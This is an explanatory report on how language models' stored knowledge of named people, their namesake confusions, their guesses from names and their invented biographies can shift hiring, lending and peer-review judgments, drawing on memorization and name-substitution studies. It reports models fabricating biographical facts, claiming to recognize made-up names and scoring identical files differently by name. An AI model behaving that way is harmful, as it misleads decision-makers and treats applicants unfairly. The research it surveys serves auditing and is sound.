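# How language models' stored knowledge of named people affects hiring, lending and other decisions

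## What a name can add to a model's judgment

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, which mentions many particular people, including politicians, athletes, surgeons and defendants in court reports. The model retains some of what was written about them. Employers and government offices now give such models files about people and ask for an assessment or a summary, and these files usually include the person's name.

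A model should assess applicants on what is in their files, but an applicant's name can bring in two kinds of outside information. The first is stored knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can use without looking anything up, such as a news story about the applicant. The second is a guess about the applicant's race, gender, origin or class, which the model can make from the name even if it knows nothing about the person. Most audits of these systems measure only the effect of these guesses.

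### How a model screens a file

For each case, software assembles a prompt, a block of text containing an instruction, the standard to apply (such as a job description) and the file itself. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a simple prompt with two résumés, a job description, and a request for a sentence or two of justification followed by "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN". If a résumé includes a name, the model receives it as part of the prompt, in the same way as the work history.

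A model's answer depends on the format requested, and a coarse format can hide the influence of a name. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tried six formats on the same résumés: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist marking each qualification present, absent or unclear, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. For one software-engineering job, deleting three required qualifications lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version of the résumé when the only options were shortlist or reject. The same format could hide a twelve-point drop caused by a name.

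It is hard to say how common this kind of screening is. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting. That figure includes scheduling interviews and placing job ads, so the share using a language model to assess applicants is probably much lower.

Current hiring products differ in how cautiously they treat names. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, sells a tool called Talent Matching that compares each résumé with weighted criteria set by a recruiter and places the applicant in a category such as Strong, Good, Partial or Limited. The company's feature list shows OpenAI as the provider behind the tool and lists résumé data, job-post data and user input as the inputs. Employ, which owns the applicant-tracking systems Lever, JazzHR and Jobvite, is more cautious about names. According to its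 *Talent Fit AI Brief*, its software anonymizes the résumé before sending it to an outside model, which returns a yes or no on fit, with an explanation.

Outside hiring, a model may only summarize, without giving a verdict. The British Home Office has a tool that condenses asylum interview transcripts, some 50 pages or longer, for the official who decides the claim. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary first and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In an April 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister said that officials must still read all the evidence.

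In all three cases a person formally decides, which is a real safeguard but may not catch everything. A recruiter with four hundred applicants who starts with the "Strong" pile may never open the "Limited" one. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that a model's biased recommendations change reviewers' decisions. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported a survey in which only 26% of companies required human oversight of every rejection.

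Vendors often stress that their tools use only the data in the file. Greenhouse, for example, says on its *Candidate Insights* page that a feature for answering recruiters' questions about a single candidate uses only records already in the customer's account. That may be an entirely accurate description of what the software retrieves, but it does not cover what the OpenAI model writing the answer learned in training, which limits on retrieval cannot remove.

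### How a name comes to carry facts

Suppose a few hundred web pages mention a surgeon, mostly in connection with a lawsuit. Each time the model trains on one of those pages, its internal numbers change slightly, making words like "negligence" more likely to follow her name. After enough repetitions, the model can complete sentences about her correctly. But it has no entry for her that anyone could open and correct, and usually no record of which page a fact came from or whether a later page retracted it.

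The tone of what has been written about a person enters a model's judgment in the same way. If most pages that mention someone are admiring, the model is more likely to use admiring words near the name, whether or not it can produce a fact to justify them. This is an attitude only in a loose sense, but it has a similar effect, because the name influences the text that follows it, including any score.

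Staufer and Morehouse (2026) note in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that training data inevitably includes personal information, some of which people posted by accident or under different expectations of privacy. This information covers some people far more than others. Staufer and Morehouse found that most of the models they tested gave consistent answers far more often for famous people than for made-up names. They also caution that consistency is a poor guide to truth. For example, several models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person writes with.

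### Five routes from a name to a decision

Group inference doesn't require the model to know anything about the applicant. The model has learned which names are common among women, Black Americans, or people from a particular region, and what the web tends to say about those groups. Names that suggest the same group have roughly the same effect. Researchers have studied this route most, partly because they could reuse the method of older experiments in which human employers received identical résumés under different names.

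Individual recall is the use of stored knowledge about the particular person named. This knowledge may be accurate, which makes the objection to using it less obvious. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, illustrate the objection with a text that names a famous actor but doesn't mention any occupation. If a model is asked to report the occupation stated in the text, "actor" is the wrong answer, even though it is true of the person. In hiring, individual recall also raises a problem of fairness, because the well-documented applicant has in effect undergone a background check that the others did not, and has no chance to respond to it.

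Namesake error occurs when a model applies what it learned about one person to another with the same or a similar name. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses two real people named Peter Cusack as a test case. One is a London musician known for albums built on field recordings. The other played rugby league for the Sydney Roosters and worked part-time as a plumber. If a third Peter Cusack applied for a job as a sound engineer, a model that confused him with the musician might rate him more highly. The same kind of error could hurt someone who applies for a job in a bank and shares a name with a convicted fraudster.

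A model may also be influenced by the reputation of the employers, universities and places named in an applicant's file. If a résumé lists five years at a firm, the model may take into account the firm's collapse or prestige, even though the résumé mentions neither. This influence is harder to condemn outright than the others, because human recruiters also know which universities are selective, and where someone worked is part of the evidence. It becomes a problem when the reputation is out of date, belongs to a different organization with a similar name, or replaces evidence about what the applicant did there.

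Last, a model may invent biographical details about a person it has no stored information about, and in the justification for a score these details look just like facts. Wang and Song asked three models whether they recognized various names and told them not to guess. Two of the three still identified 14 to 20% of the names the researchers had made up as belonging to specific real people.

These routes can combine, and the output rarely shows which ones affected the judgment. Any of them could produce a low score with a bland explanation.

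### The name effect and its two parts

To get further, one needs a measurement. Let s(x, n) be the score that a model gives file x under name n, averaged over repeated runs because the same prompt does not always produce the same answer. Let p be a placeholder, a neutral label such as PERSON_1. The name effect is the change in score that comes from the name alone:

name effect = s(x, n) − s(x, p)

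Now take a set of obscure names from the same group as n, names of people about whom the model should have nothing stored. Put each on the same file and call their average score A. The name effect then splits in two:

group part = A − s(x, p)

individual part = s(x, n) − A

The two parts add up to the total effect because A cancels. The group part is the effect on anyone with a name of that kind, and the individual part is any additional effect on this applicant.

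The numbers in this example are invented. An employer scores applicants from 0 to 100 and interviews those who score at least 65. One applicant has the same name as a man whose fraud trial got heavy newspaper coverage.

| Name on the file | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| PERSON_1 | 70 |
| Five obscure names from the applicant's group | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 (average 70) |
| The applicant's own name | 48 |

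The group part is 70 − 70 = 0. The individual part is 48 − 70 = −22, so it accounts for the whole name effect. With this file, PERSON_1 and all five strangers get an interview, but the applicant does not.

An audit of group averages would find no problem here, and it would be correct about the group. Even if the auditors included the applicant's name among a hundred others that averaged 70, it would lower the average by only about a fifth of a point. If the sample also included a name that the model links to an admired entrepreneur, and the file scored 92 under that name, the two effects would cancel exactly. Greenhouse's auditor, Warden AI, checks, among other things, how names affect the treatment of applicants across ten protected classes, such as sex and ethnicity. That is worth doing, but a test organized by class is not designed to detect the effect of one particular name, as in this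 example.

The split rests on several assumptions, some of them shaky. One is that the placeholder is neutral, so that s(x, p) is the score the file would get with no name on it. But PERSON_1 is unusual text to find at the top of a résumé, and later tests of anonymization cast doubt on its neutrality. Suppose that in the example the label itself lowers the score by five points. Without the label, the file would score 75, so the whole group is losing five points, but the split still gives a group part of zero. The individual part stays at −22 because it does not contain the placeholder score. A comparison between two groups is also unaffected, because the same placeholder score cancels out.

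The comparison names also have to be obscure to the model. Two of Wang and Song's models "recognized" made-up names, which suggests that this is hard to guarantee. The comparison names must also send the same signals as the applicant's name, which can hint at age, class and region as well as race and gender. Any signal they don't share ends up in the individual part, where it looks like knowledge of the person. Wang and Song offer the best precedent for choosing comparison names. They set each of 995 public figures against up to four controls in identical text: a name with the same first name and a surname of matching origin, a name with the same surname, a version with one letter changed, and an unrelated invented name matched on region and gender. They discarded candidate controls that belonged to notable people.

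Models receive text in chunks called tokens, so even well-matched names can differ as inputs. A model may take in "Emily" as one token but "Emilee" as two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined nearly half a million first names and found only 4,052 that were a single token in all twelve of the systems they checked. They then paired single-token names with names split into several tokens, matched on group, frequency and length, and still found systematic differences in how strongly models internally linked the names to words about competence or trustworthiness. They do not claim that the splitting causes these differences, because nobody can see how often each name occurred in training. Either way, some of the individual part of a name's effect may come from its spelling rather than from anything about the person.

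Noise is also a bigger problem for one name than for an average of forty. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran every name twice on the same résumé and tested whether changing the name altered the model's text more than simply running it again. Without such a check, it is easy to read too much into a single case. Roy and colleagues found no significant difference between groups of Indian surnames, yet one model scored the same weakened résumé 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". They picked this pair after seeing the results. It illustrates how far apart the scores for two names can be, but it is not evidence that the model had stored anything about either woman.

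Even if a large individual part remains after all these checks, its cause is still unclear, because recall, namesake error and invented biography all contribute to it. A tester can narrow down the cause by asking the model separately who the person is, as Wang and Song did. The calculation mostly misses the effect of an employer's or university's reputation, because those details are in file x, which stays the same under every applicant's name. To measure that effect, a tester has to change the employer and keep the applicant the same.

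## What models know about named people

A language model can retain information about a person in two ways. It may be able to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, such as the line on a web page that gives someone's email address. Or it may have linked the person to a fact, so that it can give the fact in answer to differently worded questions. A model that correctly continues a page from its training text may still fail when someone simply asks for the address. Linked facts matter more in hiring and lending, because a prompt containing a résumé rarely looks like the training page that included the applicant's name.

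### Word-for-word repetition

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, repeats personal information from that text. They used software to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the text, then checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. For each item, they gave the model up to 80 tokens that came just before it in the original document and checked whether the model's most likely continuation was the exact string. The version with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) reproduced 13.6% of the items, while the smallest version, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model repeated nearly 20% of the email addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers.

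This test gives the model a lot of help. Screening software doesn't have the paragraph that preceded an applicant's phone number on an old forum page, and without that paragraph the rates would presumably be much lower.

An earlier study, *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023), started with 10,000 people whose name, phone number, email address and postal address appeared together in the same public training text. The researchers gave a small model, OPT-1.3B, all but one of these details and asked for the missing one. With five hand-written prompts, the exact-match rate for phone numbers was 0.0047%. It rose above 1% when the researchers used access to the model's internals to tune the prompt.

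OPT-1.3B's probabilities revealed more than its answers did. On average, the model gave a person's true contact details a higher probability than details picked at random from other people. It did the same for family relationships, but the difference for university affiliation was not statistically significant. So a model can store a fact too weakly to give it as an answer, yet still assign it a higher probability than the alternatives. This could matter when the output is a score, and a tester who reads only the answers will miss it.

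### How WikiMem looks for a link

Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) introduced WikiMem, a dataset and scoring method for finding which facts a model links to a particular person. Staufer wanted to identify what a model would have to unlearn if someone asked for their data to be erased, though regulators disagree about whether such links are legally personal data. The method is just as useful for studying what models recall about individuals.

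WikiMem represents each fact as a triple of person, property and value, such as (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). It covers 243 properties from Wikidata, a public database, ranging from occupation and spouse to blood type and "convicted of". Each property has probe sentences in several wordings, with blanks for the person and the value. A tester fills the second blank with the true value, then with each of 100 false values of the same type, and records the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the model assigns a higher probability to Paris as de Beauvoir's birthplace than to any of the 100 alternatives, it has probably learned something about where she was born.

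Raw probabilities would mislead, though, because some values are common for everybody and others are easy to guess from a name. Staufer's formula corrects for both. Let L(h, v) be the model's surprise at value v after name h, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed. A value with a probability of 37% has a surprise of 1, and a value with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3. (Staufer adds up the surprise over the whole sentence, but the name contributes the same amount for every value and so doesn't affect the ranking.) Let h₀ be a generic subject, such as "This person", and let h′ stand for names that look similar to h. Then:

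score(h, v) = [L(h₀, v) − L(h, v)] − α × average of [L(h₀, v) − L(h′, v)]

The first bracket measures how much less surprising the value becomes when the person's name replaces "This person". The bracket after α measures the same decrease for the similar names, and α sets how much of that decrease to subtract. Staufer set α to 1.

Suppose an obscure man called Tomasz Wrzos is a botanist whose native language is Polish. All the numbers below are invented.

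| Value | L after "This person" | L after his name | Average L after similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish (true) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 − 3.9 = 0.1 |
| Swedish (false) | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 | −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Botanist (true) | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 − 0.2 = 3.8 |
| Teacher (false) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 |

The model gives "teacher" a higher probability than "botanist" after his name, about 8% against 5%, but only because so many people are teachers. "Botanist" comes out ahead when each word's probability is compared with its probability after "This person". That comparison alone cannot distinguish his language from his occupation, because his name lowers the surprise at "Polish" and at "botanist" by the same 4.0. Comparing his name with similar names does distinguish them. Any Polish-looking name makes "Polish" likely, so subtracting the effect of similar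 names leaves almost nothing, and the false answer "Swedish" even comes out slightly ahead. Similar names barely raise the probability of "botanist", so most of that gain must come from something the model has learned about this name in particular.

When α is 1, the generic subject cancels out of the formula, leaving the average surprise after similar names minus the surprise after the person's own name. For "botanist", this is 6.8 − 3.0 = 3.8. The individual part of the name effect is the same kind of comparison, and it also leaves out the placeholder.

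Staufer counts a fact as memorized if a true value ranks first. He also computes a strength, starting with the margin between the top value's score and that of the highest-scoring false value. For "botanist", the margin is 3.8 − (−0.4) = 4.2. He then calculates every candidate's margin against its highest-scoring rival, subtracts the average of these margins from the top value's margin, and divides the result by their standard deviation. If the average were −5.0 and the standard deviation 2.3, the strength would be (4.2 + 5.0) ÷ 2.3 = 4.0.

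The weak point is the choice of similar names. Staufer's examples for "Jane Doe" are "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". "Enaj" doesn't suggest a woman the way "Jane" does, so some group inference may remain after the subtraction and be counted as individual recall. For famous people, the formula can instead undercount recall. Wang and Song found that recent models reliably identified the intended public figure when one letter of the name was changed. If a model treats a misspelled name as the real person's, the formula subtracts genuine knowledge of that person.

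### Fame and model size

Staufer tested 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on 200 people from Wikidata. Half had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. He used the five most common properties: occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship. For each property, he used one basic sentence and ten paraphrases.

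Every model did substantially better on the well-known people. LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had a memorization rate of 38.8% for them and 22.4% for the others. These rates penalize a model for failing on some of the wordings, though the paper isn't entirely consistent about how. One passage describes the share of wordings that succeed, while another requires all eleven to succeed. If a single successful wording is enough, the same model's rate for well-known people exceeds 80% on every property. Random guessing would achieve only about 10%, assuming one true value among 101 and eleven independent tries. The model had therefore stored most of these facts, but whether it produced them depended heavily on the wording.

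Everyone in the "lesser-known" half has a Wikidata entry, which most job applicants don't, so the 22.4% figure is probably far too high for an ordinary applicant.

The effect of model size is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. These are the memorization rates for the lesser-known people:

| Models compared | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M and 6.9B | 4.4% | 11.7% |
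| Pythia, 6.9B and 12B | 11.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 30B | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8B and 70B | 22.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral, 7B and 24B | 13.5% | 6.9% |

In three of the five comparisons, the larger model did worse. But the strength of the links that did exist kept growing, from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 in the largest LLaMA. Staufer suggests that larger models hold facts with more certainty, but not necessarily more facts. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had nothing memorized for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. When Staufer questioned it about five of them, with hints from their Wikipedia pages, its answers were only general. He suspects that its developer filtered the training text or removed duplicates.

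*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives stronger evidence that larger models know more. It uses 1,400 questions about obscure facts that a model can't infer from other information, such as the exact year an organization began. Some questions are about researchers, but AI researchers are excluded because a model could infer their field from where they publish. The number of facts a model knows rises with the logarithm of its parameter count, so each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of facts. WikiMem's five properties are much easier to guess, which may partly explain its less clear result. Bigger models probably know more about obscure people, though what a developer puts into the training text can outweigh a threefold difference in size.

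These are mostly small or old models by current standards. The best evidence for late 2026 comes from Wang and Song, who tested three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 995 public figures. The models correctly identified gender more than 99.9% of the time, and whether the person was alive 95 to 97% of the time. They were somewhat less accurate on country of residence, where a person's birthplace, citizenship and current home can all differ. They recognized the third of the figures with the fewest page views about as consistently as the rest. A current model will very probably recognize a given public figure.

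### Ordinary people

Most applicants are not public figures, and Staufer and Morehouse have the most direct evidence of what models know about such people. They adapted WikiMem into a tool called LMP2 that works with commercial models, and used it to test eight models on 50 features of a person. To check the method, they compared results for 100 famous people with results for 100 invented names.

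Grok-3 did best on the famous people, with an F1 score of 0.54. (F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the true answers it finds, and 1 is perfect.) GPT-5 scored 0.47, and the three small open models averaged 0.22. The large models did well on some sensitive facts, including religion, party membership and sexual orientation, where often more than 80% of their answers were correct. They did badly on net worth and stepparents. GPT-4o and GPT-5 got at least 83% of dates of birth right, which they could not have done by guessing.

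Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 people living in 19 EU countries, who entered their own names, chose three features each and judged the answers. The top answer from GPT-4o, the only model used in this part of the study, was right 45% of the time overall and at least 60% of the time on 11 of the 50 features. The table lists those 11, followed by some that an employer might care about more.

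| Feature | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 7 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 51 | 84% |
| Native language | 43 | 77% |
| Eye color | 39 | 72% |
| Hair color | 31 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 10 | 71% |
| Awards received | 2 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 19 | 63% |
| Citizenship | 18 | 62% |
| Place of education | 6 | 60% |
| Academic degree | 4 | 17% |
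| Employer | 1 | 14% |
| Occupation | 2 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 2 | 4% |

The list of 11 features is less alarming than the total, because GPT-4o could guess several of them without knowing the person. A first name usually indicates gender, and a full name often suggests a native language and citizenship. For sexual orientation, the most common answer is right for most adults. GPT-4o was right about seven of the eight participants who asked how many people they had killed, but models answered "0" to this question about 80% of the time in the tests on famous and invented names. The award result is based on only three people.

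GPT-4o's accuracy on eye and hair color remained fairly high even for participants with less common colors. It should have done badly on them if it had simply given the most common answer. Staufer and Morehouse consider the result difficult to explain by naive guessing, but they call the analysis exploratory and can't rule out that GPT-4o used cues from names.

Another possible explanation is that the tool's prompts contained hints. Commercial chat models don't provide scores for sentences that a tester supplies, so LMP2 asked GPT-4o to complete words from their first letters. These included the first two letters of the participant's true answer, along with 20 random pairs of letters, each in five wordings. A participant with blue eyes would have had "bl" in some of the prompts, and one with brown eyes "br". The random pairs always contained a vowel, so neither "bl" nor "br" could be among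 them. Only 5 of the 105 prompts for a feature with one true answer contained the hint. But if the other 100 produced scattered answers, five consistent ones might have been enough to rank the true answer first. The tool also subtracts the model's predictions for "This person", which should remove some of the hint's effect but perhaps not all.

Other results suggest that models were guessing from names. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common names (50.0%), even though people with rare names should be easier for a model to recall as individuals.

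The best sign that GPT-4o recalled individuals is that it was right about 60.8% of the features that participants had seen or posted online, and 32.2% of the others. But some features are easier to guess than others, and some appear online more often. Most participants who chose gender said it was online, while few who chose height did, and GPT-4o got nobody's height right. Occupation is a better test, because it is often online but hard to guess from a name. Of the 30 people who chose it, 25 said the information was online, and GPT-4o was right about two of them. The word-completion format makes it harder to get answers of several words right, including many job titles, so two may be an underestimate. Even so, these results give little evidence that GPT-4o had learned the careers of ordinary Europeans.

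A few participants may have been exceptions. GPT-4o's answers about the participants fell into two clusters, some about as consistent as its answers about famous people and others closer to its answers about invented names. This could be because some participants had a substantial web presence, or only because some features are easier than others. LMP2 can't distinguish these explanations, because it subtracts the generic-subject baseline but leaves out WikiMem's adjustment for similar names. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, that a correct output looks the same whether the model recalled a record, inferred the answer from cues or relied on what is common in the population.

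### Invented facts about obscure people

When a model has nothing stored about a person, it can decline to answer or make something up. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on made-up technical terms, cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more about subjects that were rarer in their training text. It also finds that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones. The pattern probably carries over to people, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both claimed to recognize some of Wang and Song's made-up names.

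In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, describes asking models for his own biography and counting the false statements. He chose himself because he could check every claim, is not widely known and knows of nobody with the same name. Of the 33 models in his full results, 13 made no errors. Others named the wrong doctoral supervisor or wrongly gave him a postdoctoral position at McGill, and three credited him with a prestigious European research grant he never won. An error like the last one might benefit an applicant at the expense of another.

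Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, but the later Gemini 3 Pro preview made four. The test covered one man and used one prompt, so small differences mean little. Shorter biographies also have fewer chances for error. The shortest came from a model with no errors, and the longest, eight times as long, came from the model with the most.

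Larger tests give a similarly wide range of error rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), seven models without web browsing had error rates from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, which checks the claims in biographies that a model writes. *FactNet* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 31.7% of English questions about relationships involving people and organizations, and declined to answer only 2.5%.

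Much of the variation comes from how often a model declines to answer when it would otherwise guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on the same test of general facts. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered nearly as many correctly (22%) but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest. A screening prompt that requires a score for every applicant gives the model no comparable way to decline.

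Fame reduces these errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to pick which of two scientists fitted a description. They made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which a simple preference for famous names would not explain. For one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The paper attributes the mistakes to particular links, for example between a scientist and an institution or award, that override a detail in the question. If that is right, applicants with little about them online may be at greater risk of this kind of error than either celebrities or complete unknowns, because the model has some information about them but not enough to answer correctly. Nobody seems to have tested this on job applicants.

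### From a probe to an applicant's file

Most of these tests give the model little more than a name. A résumé adds employers, a university and a city, which could help the model distinguish the applicant from others with the same name. Evidence is mixed on whether such context brings out more stored knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that adding a person's phone number to the prompt made OPT-1.3B about five times as likely to produce the right email address. Staufer put up to four true facts about the person before each probe sentence and found that memorization rates fell in every model. He assumes the extra facts made several continuations plausible and so spread the probability more thinly. A phone number is also nearly unique to its owner, whereas citizenship and birthplace apply to many people. A résumé contains both kinds of detail, so neither experiment closely matches résumé screening.

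These results also don't show that a model uses its stored knowledge when it scores an applicant. A probe tests whether the model can produce a fact about the person, while a screening prompt has it rate how well a file matches a job description. A model might be able to name the handball club an applicant once played for and still give the same score it would have given a stranger. Conversely, an association too weak to rank the true value first in a list of 101 might still shift the odds between a 3 and a 4 out of 5. Staufer and Morehouse say that their method can't predict how often the associations they found would surface in daily use. To find out whether stored knowledge changes a decision, a tester has to measure the name's effect on the decision itself.

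## Experiments with famous names

Researchers can test whether a model's knowledge of a particular person affects its judgment by putting a famous name on a text about someone else and comparing the model's output with its output for ordinary names. This tests individual recall and namesake error together. A file headed "Michael Jordan" could belong to the basketball player or to an accountant in Ohio, and only the rest of the file can show which.

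### First names in GPT-2

An early version of this test used only first names. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave the language models of the time short phrases ending in a first name and recorded the most likely next word. These are the probabilities from the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019:

| First name and next word | Name alone | After "A new report from CNN says that" | After "A newly published biography of" | After "I want to introduce you to my best friend" |
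|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald, Trump | 70.8% | 99.0% | 93.2% | 34.1% |
| Hillary, Clinton | 80.9% | 91.6% | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| Bernie, Sanders | 66.8% | 95.9% | 84.8% | 24.9% |

When a text introduced somebody's best friend as "Donald", GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of about one in three as the next word. "Trump" is a sensible guess in a CNN report but a poor one for a friend, because many people are called Donald (the name ranked 15th in the 1990 US census data on common names). GPT-2's predictions depended more on context when several famous people shared a name. After "Marco", its top choice was "Rubio" in the news report (98.1%) and "Polo" in the biography (68.4%).

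The training text made a large difference. Averaged over the four phrases, the largest GPT-2 model, trained on web pages, chose the right surname for 45% of a list of people in the news. The original GPT, trained mainly on fiction, did so for 5%.

The researchers also had each model write 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and of the same phrase with other names, then scored them with software that detects negative language. In the largest GPT-2 model, Donald's continuations averaged 0.546 for negativity, against 0.331 across all the names. But Alice scored higher, at 0.620, and Judy scored 0.520, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model was associating the name with a famous person.

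For the reading tests, Shwartz and colleagues used two other models, RoBERTa and XLNet. They wrote 26 templates with slots for two people and a question about them. In a made-up example, Hillary lends Emily a book and the question is who owns it. Swapping the names should change the answer from Hillary to Emily. They counted "flips", cases in which swapping the names changed which role (here, lender or borrower) the model picked.

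| Training of RoBERTa-large before the test | Flips, all names | Flips, Hillary |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 9.8% | 34.6% |
| RACE, then SQuAD | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Winogrande | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| RACE, then Winogrande | 0.2% | 2.4% |

SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia articles, where a name usually refers to a real and often famous person, while Winogrande consists of short puzzles about two people with arbitrary names. The researchers speculate that the model learned from the puzzles to treat names as interchangeable. Training on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, also seemed to help. Part of the difference could come from accuracy, since the Winogrande version got more of the templates right (90.5% against 82.2%), and a model that is right both times cannot flip. Accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a smaller XLNet model trained on SQuAD was right only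 54.5% of the time and flipped on just 7.3%.

Shwartz and colleagues imagined a screening system that rejects an applicant named Donald because of his name's negative associations, but they did not test one. The models they studied are now mainly of historical interest. Résumés also normally include a surname, which should keep a model from associating the applicant with most famous Donalds.

### Celebrities in everyday stories

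*Fame Bias* (Ji and Rzepka, 2024) used full names. The researchers took the names of about 100 famous people, including Taylor Swift and Joseph Stalin, from Wikipedia's most popular pages, and 100 ordinary names, such as Thomas Barker and Jeanne Martin, from a genealogy site. They inserted these names, matched by gender, into two existing tests. In one, a model reads a short story about daily life and picks the better of two endings. In the other, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

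The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. In most cases, changing the names lowered accuracy on the stories, and famous names lowered it more than ordinary ones. The sentence task gave similar results. For smaller models trained specifically for the sentence task, the paper's text lists accuracies of 0.8378, 0.8216, 0.8378 and 0.5621 but does not match them to the lists of names. The last figure is much lower than the others, but the text does not show that famous names caused the drop.

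Ji and Rzepka also ran the texts through VADER, a tool that scores sentiment using a fixed word list and some rules. VADER has no stored information about Stalin or Swift, and its scores hardly changed when the names were replaced (similarities were above 97%). This makes it less likely that the substitutions simply changed the sentiment of the wording itself.

It is less clear why famous names confused the models. A model might choose the wrong ending to a story in which Joseph Stalin forgets his lunch because the story is implausible, rather than because of negative associations with Stalin. The reason may matter little to a person being screened, though. Ji and Rzepka point out that nearly 4,000 people in the United States are called Michael Jordan, according to the genealogy site. A model that associates the name with the Chicago Bulls could treat a file about any of them as slightly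 implausible. As a remedy, the researchers tried replacing names with random strings, but this also changed the models' answers.

### Prominent economists as authors

Academic peer review offers a more realistic test, because the reviewer has a long document to judge and the author's reputation is not supposed to count. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes ran two such experiments in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025). The larger one covered 1,220 economics papers, but the researchers attached names to only 330 of them, giving 8,910 evaluations. They presented each of these papers anonymously, under the names of leading male and female economists, and under randomly generated men's and women's names. They also varied the author's university. Four models rated the papers for a top journal, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

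The table shows how much each kind of name changed the rating compared with the anonymous version. The "extra" columns give the effect of leading economists' names minus the effect of random names of the same gender.

| Model | Leading men | Random men | Extra | Leading women | Random women | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.393 | 0.085 | 0.308 | 0.289 | 0.103 | 0.186 |
| Claude | 0.026 | −0.053 | 0.079 | −0.039 | −0.081 | 0.042 |
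| Gemma | 0.401 | 0.014 | 0.387 | 0.347 | 0.029 | 0.318 |
| LLaMA | 0.230 | 0.029 | 0.201 | 0.181 | 0.040 | 0.141 |

The extra roughly corresponds to the individual part of a name effect. It makes up most of the effect for GPT, Gemma and LLaMA. Claude shows little or no extra, either because it did not recognize the economists or because it recognized them but gave them no credit. The researchers did not ask the models who the names belonged to, so the results do not show which explanation is right.

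Putting a leading male economist's name on an anonymous paper raised GPT's rating of it by about 0.3 points on a six-point scale. GPT's ratings did not vary much with quality. It rated papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th only 0.302 points below papers from the top 25 journals, a smaller difference than the name made.

GPT rated papers slightly higher under random women's names than under random men's (0.103 against 0.085), so an auditor using only those names would have found no penalty for women. But it rated the same papers about a tenth of a point lower under the names of leading female economists than under those of leading male economists. Gemma and LLaMA also favored the leading men. This could be a bias against successful women, or the men might be more famous. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it did not match the economists on how much people have written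 about them.

Random men's and women's names both raised GPT's ratings significantly, and random women's names lowered Claude's, although the paper's text states that random names made no statistically detectable difference. Subtracting the random-name effect corrects for this only if the random names match the economists' names well, and the paper describes matching them only by gender.

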